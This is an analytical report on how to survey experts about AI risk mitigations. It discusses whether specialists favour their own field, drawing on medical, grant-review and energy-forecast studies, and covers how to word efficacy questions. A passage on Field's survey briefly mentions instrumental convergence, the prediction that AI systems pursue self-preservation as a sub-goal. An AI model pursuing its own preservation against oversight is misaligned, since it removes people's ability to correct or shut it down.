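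The published results split respondents by when they expect AGI, not by the work they do, so they can't show whether specialists favour their own field. If many respondents were technical researchers, the ranking would be evidence against that bias, but a group of policy specialists could have produced the same ranking. The question was also about additional resources, and someone can believe that technical research reduces risk more than anything else and still think it already has most of the money it can use. The organisers chose whom to invite, so the results describe only one part of the field. One critic guessed that the invited circle represents about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

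### Whether experts worry most about their own subject

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues named no measures, and its severity ratings cannot show whether experts overrate the risks they specialise in, because only specialists in each risk rated its severity. For example, only 34 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, and the other 238 might have given it a much lower probability of catastrophe, or a higher one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about their own sub-areas. The survey of technical research areas also lacks ratings from outsiders.

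The Delphi study's question about top concerns avoids this problem, because every expert could choose three risks. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so an analyst could probably compare specialists with everybody else, which the overall figures don't allow. For example, 84 experts claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and 26.8% of all the experts who answered the question put that risk in their top three. That percentage is consistent with about 40% of specialists and 21% of the others choosing it, but also with both groups choosing it at the same rate.

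The comparison would be a little blurred. The average expert in the study claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks, so "specialist" would often mean someone with a broad interest in AI risk. The published breakdown of participants covers where they work but not their discipline. People also often choose what to study because it worries them, as when a biologist moves into biosecurity after reading about engineered pathogens, so their concern may not come from loyalty to their field.

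### How far groups disagree about the size of the risk

Groups of AI experts differ most clearly on how dangerous AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of the 1,090 contacted. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for four of the statements.

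| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers disagreed much more strongly than the others that the risks are overstated. They differed from academics by 1.7 points, more than three times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But all nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of 1/7 (1.57 is 11/7, for example), which suggests that only seven of them rated these statements. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single fellowship, which Field himself belonged to, and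 people from elsewhere in AI safety might have been less worried or agreed with each other less.

The last row is the most relevant to favouritism because people were judging the work of a field. If safety researchers were partial to their own work, they should have rejected the statement most firmly, but people in industry disagreed with it slightly more strongly, and all three averages are close. With groups this small, the result doesn't rule out favouritism. The statement also combines two complaints, and a safety researcher might well agree that her work slows progress but deny that it wastes time.

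Field also found that the experts who worried least tended to know least about ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Understanding the arguments may make people concerned, or people who are already concerned may be more likely to read about them. Safety researchers were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts, so a sceptical engineer could reply that it is the worried experts who lack knowledge. If two fields rated a measure differently, it would be similarly hard to tell whether one field knew more or whether its members' existing views had shaped what they learned.

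Disagreement about the size of the risk can also be mistaken for favouritism. Suppose technical specialists put the baseline risk at 20% and governance specialists put it at 2%. (These figures are invented, and Field's groups don't correspond to the two disciplines.) Suppose also that both groups agree a technical measure removes 30% of the risk and a governance measure removes 20%. If a survey asks how many percentage points each measure takes off the risk, they will give the following answers.

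| Reduction in percentage points (invented figures) | Technical measure | Governance measure |
|---|---|---|
| Technical specialists | 6 | 4 |
| Governance specialists | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The formula for the own-field gap gives (6 + 0.4 − 4 − 0.6) / 2, or 0.9 percentage points, even though the two groups agree completely about how well both measures work. The formula adjusts for generosity only by removing a fixed amount that a group adds to every rating, but the technical specialists' higher baseline multiplies their answers. If the survey asks what share of the risk each measure removes, the gap is (30 + 20 − 20 − 30) / 2, or zero, which is correct. An agreement scale could mislead in a similar way if people who think a risk is tiny see little point in agreeing that anything would "effectively reduce" it.

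## Own-field bias in medicine, research funding and energy forecasts

The data on own-field bias are better in other professions than in AI. Researchers have asked large random samples of doctors about each other's treatments, assigned grant proposals to reviewers at random, and compared reviewers' decisions with a later measure of each project's quality. Some experts favoured their own field, some were harder on it than outsiders were, and in some fields insiders and outsiders hardly differed.

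### Doctors and the treatments they deliver

Many men whose prostate cancer has not spread can have either surgery, which urologists perform, or radiotherapy, which radiation oncologists deliver. *Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists* (2000) reports a postal survey of random samples of both specialties in the United States, answered by 504 urologists and 559 radiation oncologists. For men with a mid-grade tumour and a life expectancy of more than ten years, 93% of urologists preferred surgery, while 72% of radiation oncologists considered surgery and external beam radiotherapy equivalent. For most types of tumour, both specialties were significantly more likely to recommend their own treatment than the other specialty's.

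If 72% of radiation oncologists called the treatments equivalent, at most 28% can have preferred surgery, 65 points below the urologists' figure. Sampling error is only a few points in groups of this size, and non-response can't explain the whole gap either. The response rates were 64% for urologists and 76% for radiation oncologists. Even if none of the urologists who didn't reply preferred surgery and all of the radiation oncologists who didn't reply did, 59.5% of urologists would prefer surgery, compared with at most 45.3% of radiation oncologists, a gap of 14 points.

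The survey had a crossed design, meaning that people from each field rated the treatments of both, but this design can't show which group is closer to the truth. Most radiation oncologists were even-handed, but that makes the urologists the biased group only if the treatments really are equivalent. If surgery was better for these men, the urologists were right, and the radiation oncologists may have been even-handed out of loyalty to radiotherapy.

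Doctors in both specialties reported giving patients similar estimates of the risk of complications, so their disagreement about what to recommend probably came from something else, such as how well they thought each treatment cures cancer, how they weighed the outcomes, or bias towards their own specialty. Experts might likewise disagree less about how well an AI risk measure works than about whether companies should adopt it, though one survey of doctors is weak evidence for that.

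The specialties also differed on a question that didn't involve choosing between their treatments. Among radiation oncologists, 43% supported routine blood tests for prostate cancer in men aged 80 and over, compared with 16% of urologists. Two fields can evidently differ for reasons other than a preference for their own methods.

Doctors' answers to hypothetical questions may not reflect what happens to patients. Medical Xpress (2010) reports that researchers compared Medicare patients' visits to specialists with their later treatment and concluded that specialists' preferences may affect treatment. Patient Care's *ASCO*, a report from a meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, describes an analysis of data on 85,000 men, in which most of the younger Medicare-age patients who saw only a urologist before deciding had surgery. However, these men were not randomly assigned to specialists,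 and a man who already wants surgery has less reason to see anyone else. Older men overwhelmingly chose hormone treatment or watchful waiting, so the specialist's preference was not the only influence.

Experts' preference for their own field may have more influence where the evidence is unsettled. In *Radiotherapy after Radical Prostatectomy*, Lavallée, Fergusson and colleagues (2013) say there is no consensus on radiotherapy for men who have already had surgery, and they found that urologists and radiation oncologists also differ over it.

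Some organisers of medical panels plan for such differences. Panels that follow a method developed at RAND, a US research organisation, rate how appropriate a treatment is for particular kinds of patient. According to *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, a RAND panel has five academics and four practising clinicians, chosen so that no specialty dominates. *The impact of patient preferences and costs* describes two panels on spinal manipulation and mobilisation for chronic back and neck pain. Their organisers recruited both experts who used these techniques in their practice and experts who did not. Such rules show that organisers expect a gap, but they don't measure its size.

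### Grant reviewers who are better informed and more partial

The prostate cancer survey can't separate partiality from better knowledge, but Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) does so for scientists who review grant applications at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Li concludes that reviewers are both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Unless another source is named, the estimates below come from an earlier draft, Li's *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), which explains the method step by step.

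Li collected 93,558 applications for the NIH's main research grant from 1992 to 2005. Committees of scientists score these applications, and the NIH funds those with the best scores until the money runs out. Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

Reviewers tend to cite good scientists, so applicants with many close reviewers would do better even if every reviewer were impartial. To get round this, Li used the difference between the two kinds of member on each committee. Permanent members serve for four years, while temporary members join when needed. Permanent members have more influence, partly because they typically handle eight to ten applications each, while temporary members handle one or two. But the two groups have similar publication records, and many scientists serve in both roles at different times.

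Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Applicants cited by one reviewer each, for example, should be equally good on average, whether or not that reviewer is a permanent member. If those cited by a permanent member do better, the likely reason is the reviewer's influence. The online appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* supports the assumption of equal quality, showing that application quality was statistically similar whichever kind of reviewer had cited the applicant.

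The comparison removed most of the apparent favouritism. Before any adjustment, each additional close permanent reviewer was associated with a 3.3-percentage-point higher chance of funding, a 15.3% increase relative to the average chance of 21.4%. Adjusting for applicants' publications and past grants reduced this to 1.5 points, or 7.1%. Comparing only applicants with the same total number of close reviewers reduced it to about 0.7 points, or 3.1%. This last figure may underestimate the effect of a close reviewer, because it captures only the difference between having a permanent and a temporary one.

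To find out how much of the remaining advantage was partiality, Li needed to measure the quality of every application, including the rejected ones. She counted citations to papers that each applicant published on the same topic within a year of the committee's decision. Applicants for this grant often propose research they have nearly finished, so they tend to publish it whether or not they win. A year is also too short for the grant to have paid for much of the work. As a check, Li compared funded and unfunded applications with the same score and found that their measured quality was similar.

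A reviewer who is partial to their own field improves the chances of all applications close to it, while a reviewer who knows the field better improves the chances of the strong ones and reduces the chances of the weak ones. The figures in this table are invented.

| Chance of funding (invented figures) | Weak application | Average application | Strong application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No close reviewer | 15% | 20% | 25% |
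| Close reviewer who is only better informed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Close reviewer who is only partial | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Close reviewer who is both | 15% | 25% | 35% |

Strong applications have a 30% chance with either a better-informed reviewer or a partial one, so an analyst who looked only at strong applications couldn't tell the two apart. Li in effect fitted this equation to all the applications:

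chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × closeness + d × quality × closeness

*c* measures partiality, because it raises the chance of funding by the same amount at every level of quality. *d* measures extra knowledge, because it makes the committee's decisions depend more on quality when a reviewer is close. If quality is coded as −1, 0 or 1 for weak, average and strong applications, *c* and *d* are both 5 points in the last row of the table.

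Li's equation also adjusts for how selective each committee was, because knowledge alone can increase the number of close applications that succeed. Someone who knows little about a topic will judge most applications to be near the average and put few above a high bar. An expert can recognise the excellent ones, so she will put more above the bar even if she is impartial. Similarly, in a survey that asks experts to choose the best AI measures, specialists might choose more from their own field only because they can tell which of its measures are outstanding.

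Li found that reviewers were more likely to fund close applicants regardless of quality, but were also better at recognising good work among them. The correlation she used to measure this second effect was over 50% higher when an applicant worked in the same area as at least one permanent committee member. If committees had treated these applicants like everyone else, the quality of NIH-funded research, as measured by citations and publications, would have fallen by 2% to 3%. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), a summary of the published article, gives a figure of around 3%. In the article's abstract, Li says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

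The result depends on citations being a fair measure of quality. If reviewers valued something in their own area that citations don't reflect, Li's method would count this as partiality. The partiality can also do harm despite its net benefit. Li told the American Economic Association that a field that looks like a club may discourage people from entering it, a harm that doesn't show up in the quality of the applications.

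### Reviewers who mark their own field down

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that evaluators at a US medical school gave lower scores to research proposals close to their own field. In the experiment, the school received 150 short proposals for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease. Each of 142 researchers scored about 15 of them from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Some of these evaluators had published on the disease, some had only a co-author who had, and others had no link to it.

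The organisers assigned proposals to evaluators at random, so insiders and outsiders should have scored proposals of similar quality on average. They also hid applicants' names and had evaluators work alone. Any difference between insiders' and outsiders' scores should therefore come from how they judged the content.

Evaluators who had never published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points higher on average than those who had. Boudreau and colleagues also measured closeness more finely, by comparing each proposal's subject keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers. The most distant evaluators scored proposals 0.86 points higher than the closest ones, with a standard error of 0.33. Like the own-field gap, this estimate adjusts for each evaluator's general generosity and each proposal's general appeal. Differences between evaluators accounted for 19% of the variation in scores, so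 the adjustment is worth making. Because evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, the own-field gap in this experiment was negative.

Boudreau and colleagues found that scores rose steadily with the distance between a proposal and the evaluator's own field. This was equally true for novel and conventional proposals and for senior and junior evaluators. Insiders were not especially harsh on the very closest proposals, or on close proposals with novel ideas that might overtake their own work, as one would expect if they were marking proposals down to hold back competitors.

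The researchers think a better explanation is that experts notice more flaws in their own field. Anyone can see why a cure would be valuable, but it takes knowledge of the subject to see why a particular experiment won't work. This fits the results, but the experiment included no later measure of how good the proposals were, so it can't show whether insiders were more accurate than outsiders or too harsh.

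The choice of evaluators made a large difference to the ranking. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the proposals using only the closest evaluators' scores, proposals moved an average of 32 places from their position in the ranking based on all evaluators. Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50 places on average. Some of the movement probably comes from using fewer scores, which makes any ranking less stable.

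Boudreau and colleagues suggest several reasons why Li found the opposite. NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed the applications as a group, whereas the medical school's evaluators did neither. Li also measured closeness by whether a reviewer had cited the applicant, while Boudreau and colleagues measured it by whether the evaluator worked on similar subjects. A reviewer could want to support a scientist whose work she relies on, yet find more faults than an outsider would in an anonymous proposal on her own subject.

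### Energy experts from universities, companies and government

Forecasts of energy costs resemble efficacy estimates more closely than grant scores do, because both require experts to put a number on something that hasn't happened yet. *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini) combined 16 elicitations in which 169 experts estimated the costs of five energy technologies in 2030. It compared experts from universities, companies and the public sector, adjusting for differences such as how the organisers conducted each survey and how much research funding they told experts to assume.

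The table shows how experts' best-case estimates differed. A best-case estimate is one where the expert sees only a 10% chance that the true cost is lower.

| Technology | Academics compared with industry | Public sector compared with industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | More optimistic | More optimistic |
| Carbon capture | More optimistic | No difference reported |
| Biofuels | More pessimistic | More pessimistic |
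| Bioelectricity | No difference reported | More optimistic |
| Solar power | No appreciable difference | No difference reported |

Industry experts' optimism about their own products varies by technology. They were the most optimistic group about biofuels, but in nuclear power they were more pessimistic than academics. *The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations*, which covers three of these surveys, found that, compared with academics, industry experts expected costs to be 32% higher and public-sector experts expected them to be 14% higher.

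Nemet and colleagues suggest that experts rely on the experiences that come to mind most easily, which differ between sectors. Companies in Europe and the United States had recently built many more solar installations than nuclear plants, so academics and people in industry may have had similar ideas of what solar power costs, but not nuclear power. If this is right, experts should differ most where they have little shared experience. But five technologies are too few to test the idea properly, and the results for carbon capture rest on only 18 observations.

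These surveys can't show whether specialists favour their own technology over others, because each survey covered a single technology. Nobody compared nuclear experts' forecasts for solar power with solar experts' forecasts for nuclear power. The differences they found are between experts with different employers, much like those between experts from AI companies, academia and civil society in the survey by Schuett and colleagues.

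Experts' uncertainty depended more on how they were questioned than on where they worked. Nemet and colleagues measured uncertainty as the difference between an expert's high and low estimates, divided by the middle one. It was 33% greater in face-to-face interviews than in online or postal surveys, and about 12% greater for academics than for people in industry. Face-to-face interviews also tended to produce more optimistic best-case estimates. Someone who interviewed engineers in person and sent policy specialists an online form might therefore mistake an effect of the method for a difference between the fields.

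### What carries over to AI measures

None of these studies provides a figure that an analyst could use to correct ratings of AI measures. The gap was at least 65 points among doctors answering a survey, less than one point in NIH funding decisions, and negative at the medical school. Lowering every specialist's ratings of their own field would be a mistake, because specialists do not always exaggerate.

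The direction of the bias may depend on the task. The doctors chose between their own treatment and somebody else's, while the medical school's evaluators examined individual plans in detail. A survey that asks AI experts to choose ten measures from a list is more like the doctors' task, so it might produce a positive gap. One that asks them to assess a detailed plan for a single audit scheme might produce a negative gap, because specialists would see more ways for it to fail. This is a guess from a few studies in very different settings. Doctors also have a more direct financial interest than most researchers, since their income may depend on which treatment patients choose.

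Experts' fields may also be further apart in AI. Boudreau and colleagues point out that their evaluators were all accomplished medical researchers, so their expertise differed more by subfield than by field. A machine learning engineer and a lawyer have less in common. The engineer may know too little about regulation to see either the merits or the flaws of a licensing law, and her rating would then be closer to a guess than to a generous outsider's opinion.

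Experts from every field may also underrate many AI measures because they are new. In the medical school experiment, evaluators gave lower scores to the most novel proposals whether or not they worked on the subject. An analysis of the own-field gap wouldn't detect this bias against novelty, because a measure that everyone marks down appears to have little general appeal.

Li's separation of bias from knowledge is the hardest thing to reproduce, because it requires a measure of quality that is independent of the reviewers. Researchers can get such a measure by counting citations within a few years, following cancer patients after treatment, or eventually comparing cost forecasts with actual prices. For AI safeguards against catastrophe, the closest equivalents are partial tests. A red team can measure how often a filter blocks dangerous requests, but not how much the filter reduces the probability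 of an epidemic.

Li's results are still a good reason to let specialists rate their own field, since the NIH would probably have funded slightly worse research if it had ignored what its insiders knew. In AI, however, specialists' knowledge may not outweigh their bias. NIH reviewers could learn from decades of published results in their areas, but AI specialists have no such record for safeguards against catastrophe. They may therefore have a smaller advantage in knowledge while being just as biased.

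## Writing a question about risk reduction

Suppose the ministry asks a panel, "How effective would third-party audits be at reducing catastrophic risk from AI?" To answer, each expert has to decide what counts as catastrophic, what period the question covers, what the audits are being compared with, whose models the auditors examine and what happens if a model fails. Two experts who agree completely about audits can give different answers because they decided these points differently. Organisers can prevent much of this by specifying these points in the question.

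### The harm and the period

The threshold for harm in a question can greatly change the answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert gave a 62% probability that, by the end of 2050, AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. For an AI-related catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median forecasts for 2050 were 1% if AI progressed slowly and 5% if it progressed rapidly.

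Efficacy can depend on the threshold too. Screening orders of genetic material might stop most amateurs but few well-funded teams, and so prevent a larger share of small attacks than of very large ones. Two experts could then give different efficacies and both be right, if one pictures a thousand deaths and the other a million.

A threshold with several alternatives leaves more to interpretation. The definition of catastrophic harm used by Saeri and colleagues could be met by a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or harm in one of eight other areas, such as privacy and democratic norms. They concede that the alternatives may not be equally bad, since authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. One of their experts thought the cost of discrimination by AI would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses would reach $100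 billion in five years, which would count as catastrophic only if the threshold applies to a running total rather than to a single event.

Organisers can find some of these problems by asking a few people to think aloud as they complete a draft. Saeri and colleagues did this with six experts, who said that the original financial threshold for a catastrophe, $10 billion, was too low. Raising it to $100 billion left a gap, because the level below still ended at $10 billion and a loss of $50 billion fit neither level.

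The period matters for similar reasons. A constant annual risk of 1.25% adds up to about 6% over five years, so a respondent who overlooks the word "annual" will be wrong by a factor of nearly five. Saeri and colleagues chose five years because they thought a shorter period would tie experts' answers too closely to what AI can do now, and a longer one would add a lot of uncertainty.

A fixed period can also favour measures that start quickly. Suppose a filter and a licensing law would each halve the annual risk, but developers can switch on the filter immediately while the law takes two years to come into force. Over five years, the filter removes 50% of the risk and the law about 30%, because it is in force for three of them. Organisers should count the delay if the ministry wants to know what to do now, but give both measures the same starting date if it wants to know which works better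 once in place.

### The world without the measure

Judging a measure's efficacy means comparing a world with it to a world without it, so the question needs to describe both equally carefully. The business-as-usual scenario in the study by Saeri and colleagues assumed that organisations and governments would keep their existing practices and add no further AI-specific mitigations. A respondent who overlooked this assumption might instead have pictured the future she expected.

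The choice of baseline can greatly change a measure's estimated efficacy. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 10% if companies add no safeguards, 7% if they voluntarily adopt audits as much as she expects, and 6% if a law requires audits. The law's efficacy is 40% compared with no safeguards and 14% compared with voluntary audits. A ministry deciding whether to legislate needs the 14% figure, because the voluntary audits would happen without the law.

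One expert in the same study asked whether "harm" meant all harm involving AI or only harm that would not have happened without it. The expert gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, which makes them less likely to receive transplants. The number of deaths to blame on the formula depends on what doctors would use instead, which might be an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance would not cover.

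For biological risks, respondents have little except their imagination to fill such gaps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts these risks with cyberattacks, where a panel can start from decades of incident data. A vague description of either world is therefore likely to affect answers about biological risks.

### Who adopts the measure, and how well

A safeguard that only one company adopts may achieve little. Suppose a filter stops 80% of attacks that rely on the models it covers, and half of all would-be attackers use one company's models. If only that company adopts the filter, the filter prevents at most 40% of attacks, and it prevents none if everyone it blocks moves to an unfiltered model. The Forecasting Research Institute's study of epidemics made it clearer how widely its safeguards would apply by describing rules for frontier models in general, not for a single company.

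How well people carry out the measure is harder to specify. Uuk and colleagues told survey respondents to assume good execution and a competent regulator, but some still wanted more specific scenarios, such as a state using AI to develop a new pathogen or a non-state group fine-tuning a model (training it further) for malicious purposes.

Experts can interpret "well executed" differently. In that survey's description of third-party audits, auditors had technical access to the model, for example to fine-tune it, and would provide "a judgement — or input to a judgement" on its safety. The description didn't specify whether anyone could then stop the release. One expert could imagine a regulator blocking dangerous models, while another could imagine the company ignoring a critical report.

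A question about a risk measure is better if it describes what people do rather than what they achieve. In a question about audits, for example, organisers can specify the auditors' access, time and legal powers. If they also tell respondents that audits catch every dangerous model, they have assumed much of the effectiveness they are trying to estimate.

### Points, shares and odds

Let *p0* be the probability of the harm without the measure and *p1* the probability with it. There are three common ways to compare them:

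absolute reduction = p0 − p1

relative reduction = 1 − p1/p0

odds ratio = [p1 / (1 − p1)] / [p0 / (1 − p0)]

The relative reduction is the measure's efficacy. The odds of a harm are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 1 means that the measure has no effect, and 0.5 means that it halves the odds. The table applies the formulas to average forecasts from Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study and to the median forecasts from the epidemic study.

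| Risk | p0 | p1 | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, five years | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 points | 44% | 0.50 |
| Competitive dynamics, five years | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 points | 58% | 0.38 |
| Human-caused epidemic, one year | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.85 points | 68% | 0.32 |

The epidemic measures remove the fewest percentage points but the largest share of the risk. The relative reduction is larger for competitive dynamics than for dangerous capabilities, and rounding doesn't explain the difference. Even if the published 12% and 7% are each off by half a point, the relative reduction is between 42% and 47% for dangerous capabilities and between 55% and 61% for competitive dynamics. But different experts rated the two risks, with 120 people claiming expertise in dangerous capabilities and 68 in competitive dynamics, so some of the difference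 may come from the experts rather than the risks.

The largest absolute reductions in the Delphi study were for risks with high baselines, which have more room to fall. If mitigations halve every risk, a 20% risk falls by ten percentage points and a 6% risk by three, although the mitigations work equally well on both. Saeri and colleagues offer two other explanations: experts may consider the larger risks easier to reduce, or work on them may already be under way. Their study can't distinguish between the three. Comparing relative reductions corrects for the different baselines, but either of the other two explanations could still account for any remaining difference.

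Odds ratios are mainly useful to analysts. For small risks they add little, because they nearly equal the ratio of the two risks. The epidemic's odds ratio of 0.32, for example, is almost exactly 0.4/1.25. For large risks, odds ratios can look very different from the relative reduction. A measure that lowers a risk from 90% to 80% removes only 11% of it, but doubles the chance of escaping the harm, from 10% to 20%. The odds ratio is 0.44 for the harm and 1/0.44 for the escape, so the size of the effect is the same whichever one the analyst counts. Few experts think in odds, but analysts can calculate odds ratios from the probabilities.

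Organisers still have to choose between asking for *p1* and asking for the relative reduction directly. Rounding makes *p1* a poor choice when risks are small. An expert who rounds 0.4% up to 0.5% lowers her efficacy estimate from 68% to 60%, probably without meaning to. It seems safer to ask for the baseline risk once and then for the share of it that each measure removes.

The answer should include a range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts give a best guess and a confidence interval for each quantity. Ranges for the risk with and without the measure don't provide a range for efficacy, so organisers who want one have to ask for it. Suppose an expert puts the baseline risk between 0.5% and 5%, and the risk with the measure between 0.3% and 3%. She may be sure that the measure removes 40% of the risk, whatever the risk is. But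 an analyst who paired the extremes of her two ranges would conclude that the measure could do anything from removing 94% of the risk to multiplying it by six.

The scale should also extend below zero, because some measures could increase a risk. For example, an audit might give a company false confidence. On an agreement scale, experts who think a measure increases risk and experts who think it does nothing can both only disagree that it works.

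### "If it is adopted" and "if we make it happen"

The ministry wants to know what would happen if it introduced audits. A forecaster who estimates the risk *if governments adopt audits* may be answering a different question, because adoption can be evidence about how high the risk already was. Governments might require audits because a near-disaster has frightened them, in which case AI is probably more dangerous than expected. Or they might require them because they are competent and AI companies are careful, in which case the risk was lower to begin with.

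The answers can be far apart, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of turning out to be alarming, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance of turning out to be fairly safe, with a 2% risk. Audits halve the risk in either case. Governments have a 60% chance of adopting audits if AI is alarming and a 10% chance if it is fairly safe.

| Risk of catastrophe (invented figures) | Without audits | With audits |
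|---|---|---|
| Forecast that depends on whether governments happen to adopt audits | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Forecast if the ministry makes the choice regardless of how AI turns out | 3.6% | 1.8% |

The top row gives the answers to a *conditional* question, and the bottom row gives the answers to an *interventional* one. Audits halve the risk, but the conditional forecast is higher with audits than without, because 60% of the worlds in which governments adopt audits are alarming ones, compared with 10% of the worlds in which they don't. The top row correctly answers the conditional question, but a ministry that used it to judge audits would reject a measure that works.

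Forecasters treat precautions as evidence of risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model, some of those who expected it early noted that the AI company Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, which they took as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Research results can also be evidence of risk. In the study by Parry and colleagues, forecasters predicted that if somebody repeated the laboratory trial and found that AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. Cancelling the trial wouldn't prevent an outbreak, because the trial would be evidence of the risk and not a cause of it.

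The institute's June 2026 forecasts of AI catastrophe are conditional in this sense. They are the median expert's probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity under two scenarios, one in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, and another in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
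|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The forecasts don't show how much risk a policy of slowing AI down would remove, because they don't specify why progress is slow. The formula for relative reduction gives an 80% lower risk by 2100 when progress is slow, but existing methods might have stopped working, a war might have cut off the supply of chips, or governments might have restricted development after an accident. A treaty to slow AI down would be only one possible cause, and it would have side effects of its own, such as secret projects in countries that refused to sign. The institute itself says only that the scenarios "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress.

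Its study of epidemics reduced the problem by fixing in advance how much AI helped non-experts. Respondents therefore couldn't treat the safeguards as a clue to AI's abilities, although they could still take them as a sign that governments were competent.

Organisers can also tell respondents to assume that a lottery decides whether the measure is adopted. The worlds with and without the measure are then the same until the lottery, so adoption is not evidence about what either world is like. Respondents should still count everything the measure causes afterwards, including attempts to evade it.

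### Measures in combination

A ministry that has efficacies for several measures may want to add them up, but this gives the wrong total. Suppose two measures each remove 40% of a 10% risk and work independently, in the sense that each removes the same share of whatever risk the other leaves. One measure lowers the risk from 10% to 6%. The other removes 40% of the remaining 6% and leaves 3.6%. Together they remove 64%:

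combined efficacy = 1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.64

Adding the efficacies would give 80%, and with a third such measure 120%, which is impossible. The correct figure for three is about 78%.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely attacks, of which filtering would stop 40 and identity checks on customers would also stop 40. If the measures are independent, both would stop 16 of the same attacks, so together they would stop 64. They would stop fewer if they overlap more. With 30 attacks stopped by both, the total is only 50, and if both stop the same 40, the second measure adds nothing. Two measures can also stop more than 64 if they mostly stop different attacks, or if one needs the other to work. For example, an audit and a legal power to block releases may each be useless alone, because nobody has to act on the audit and no test ever triggers the power.

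The answers to Uuk and colleagues may include an example of measures that work better together. A ban on high-stakes uses of AI ranked higher among experts' chosen combinations than on its own, and according to its description, the ban would require companies to check who their customers are.

Working backwards from a package to its parts is equally hard. If the two sets of rules behind the 68% reduction in the epidemic study work independently, each could produce a reduction of about 43% on its own, or one could produce 60% and the other 20%. A survey that compares fields therefore has to ask about each measure separately and state which other measures are already in place. Otherwise a governance expert may imagine audits as the only safeguard, while an engineer imagines them on top of good filters and so rates them lower.

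### How vague wording can look like favouritism

The same kind of misunderstanding can create an own-field gap even when experts agree about everything. Suppose all experts think strict audits, in which a regulator can block a release, would remove 40% of a risk, and advisory audits 10%. They also agree that a filter which specialists constantly test and update would remove 40%, and a simple list of forbidden words 10%.

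Suppose a survey asks only about "audits" and "filtering", and specialists picture the strong version of their own measure and the weak version of the other. Technical experts will rate filtering at 40% and audits at 10%, and governance experts will do the reverse. The own-field gap is (40 + 40 − 10 − 10) / 2, or 30 percentage points, even though no expert is partial to their own field. If the survey described the strong version of each measure, everyone would answer 40% and the gap would be zero.

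Experts seem to fill in such details from their own knowledge. Saeri and colleagues published some of the experts' comments on "pragmatic mitigations". One expert, rating discrimination, listed bias audits, diverse training data, human oversight and basic regulatory compliance. Another, rating toxic content, mentioned safety filters, better moderation, labels on synthetic media and pressure from advertisers. Their lists should differ because the risks were different, but neither list was in the scenario.

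Specialists may picture stronger versions of their own measures, but this is only a guess. An auditor who has seen many superficial audits might picture a weaker audit than an engineer does. Vague wording could then hide the auditor's favouritism, or even lead auditors to rate audits lower than engineers do. A detailed description of the measure reduces the error in both cases. Organisers can give that description to a random half of the respondents to see how much difference the wording makes.

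### A poor question and its rewrite

The question "How effective would third-party audits be at reducing catastrophic risk from AI?" leaves all these choices to the respondent. A five-point scale from "not effective" to "very effective" would add another choice. A better version might read as follows.

> Suppose that no government requires outside audits of AI models between 1 January 2028 and 31 December 2032, but that companies and governments otherwise behave as you expect. Some companies may arrange audits voluntarily. What is the probability that a human-caused epidemic, whether or not AI plays a part, begins in this period and kills more than 100,000 people worldwide? Please give your lowest plausible, highest plausible and best estimates. Now suppose instead that on 1 January 2028 the United States, China, the United Kingdom and the European Union start to require an audit before the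 release of any AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Ten biosecurity specialists independent of the company have eight weeks to test whether the model would help a novice make a pathogen, and they may fine-tune it. The regulator can block the release. A lottery decided whether these governments would adopt the law, so its adoption is not evidence of how dangerous AI is. By what percentage would the law reduce the probability you gave above, including any side effects such as companies moving elsewhere? Please give the same three estimates, using a negative number if you think the law would increase the risk.

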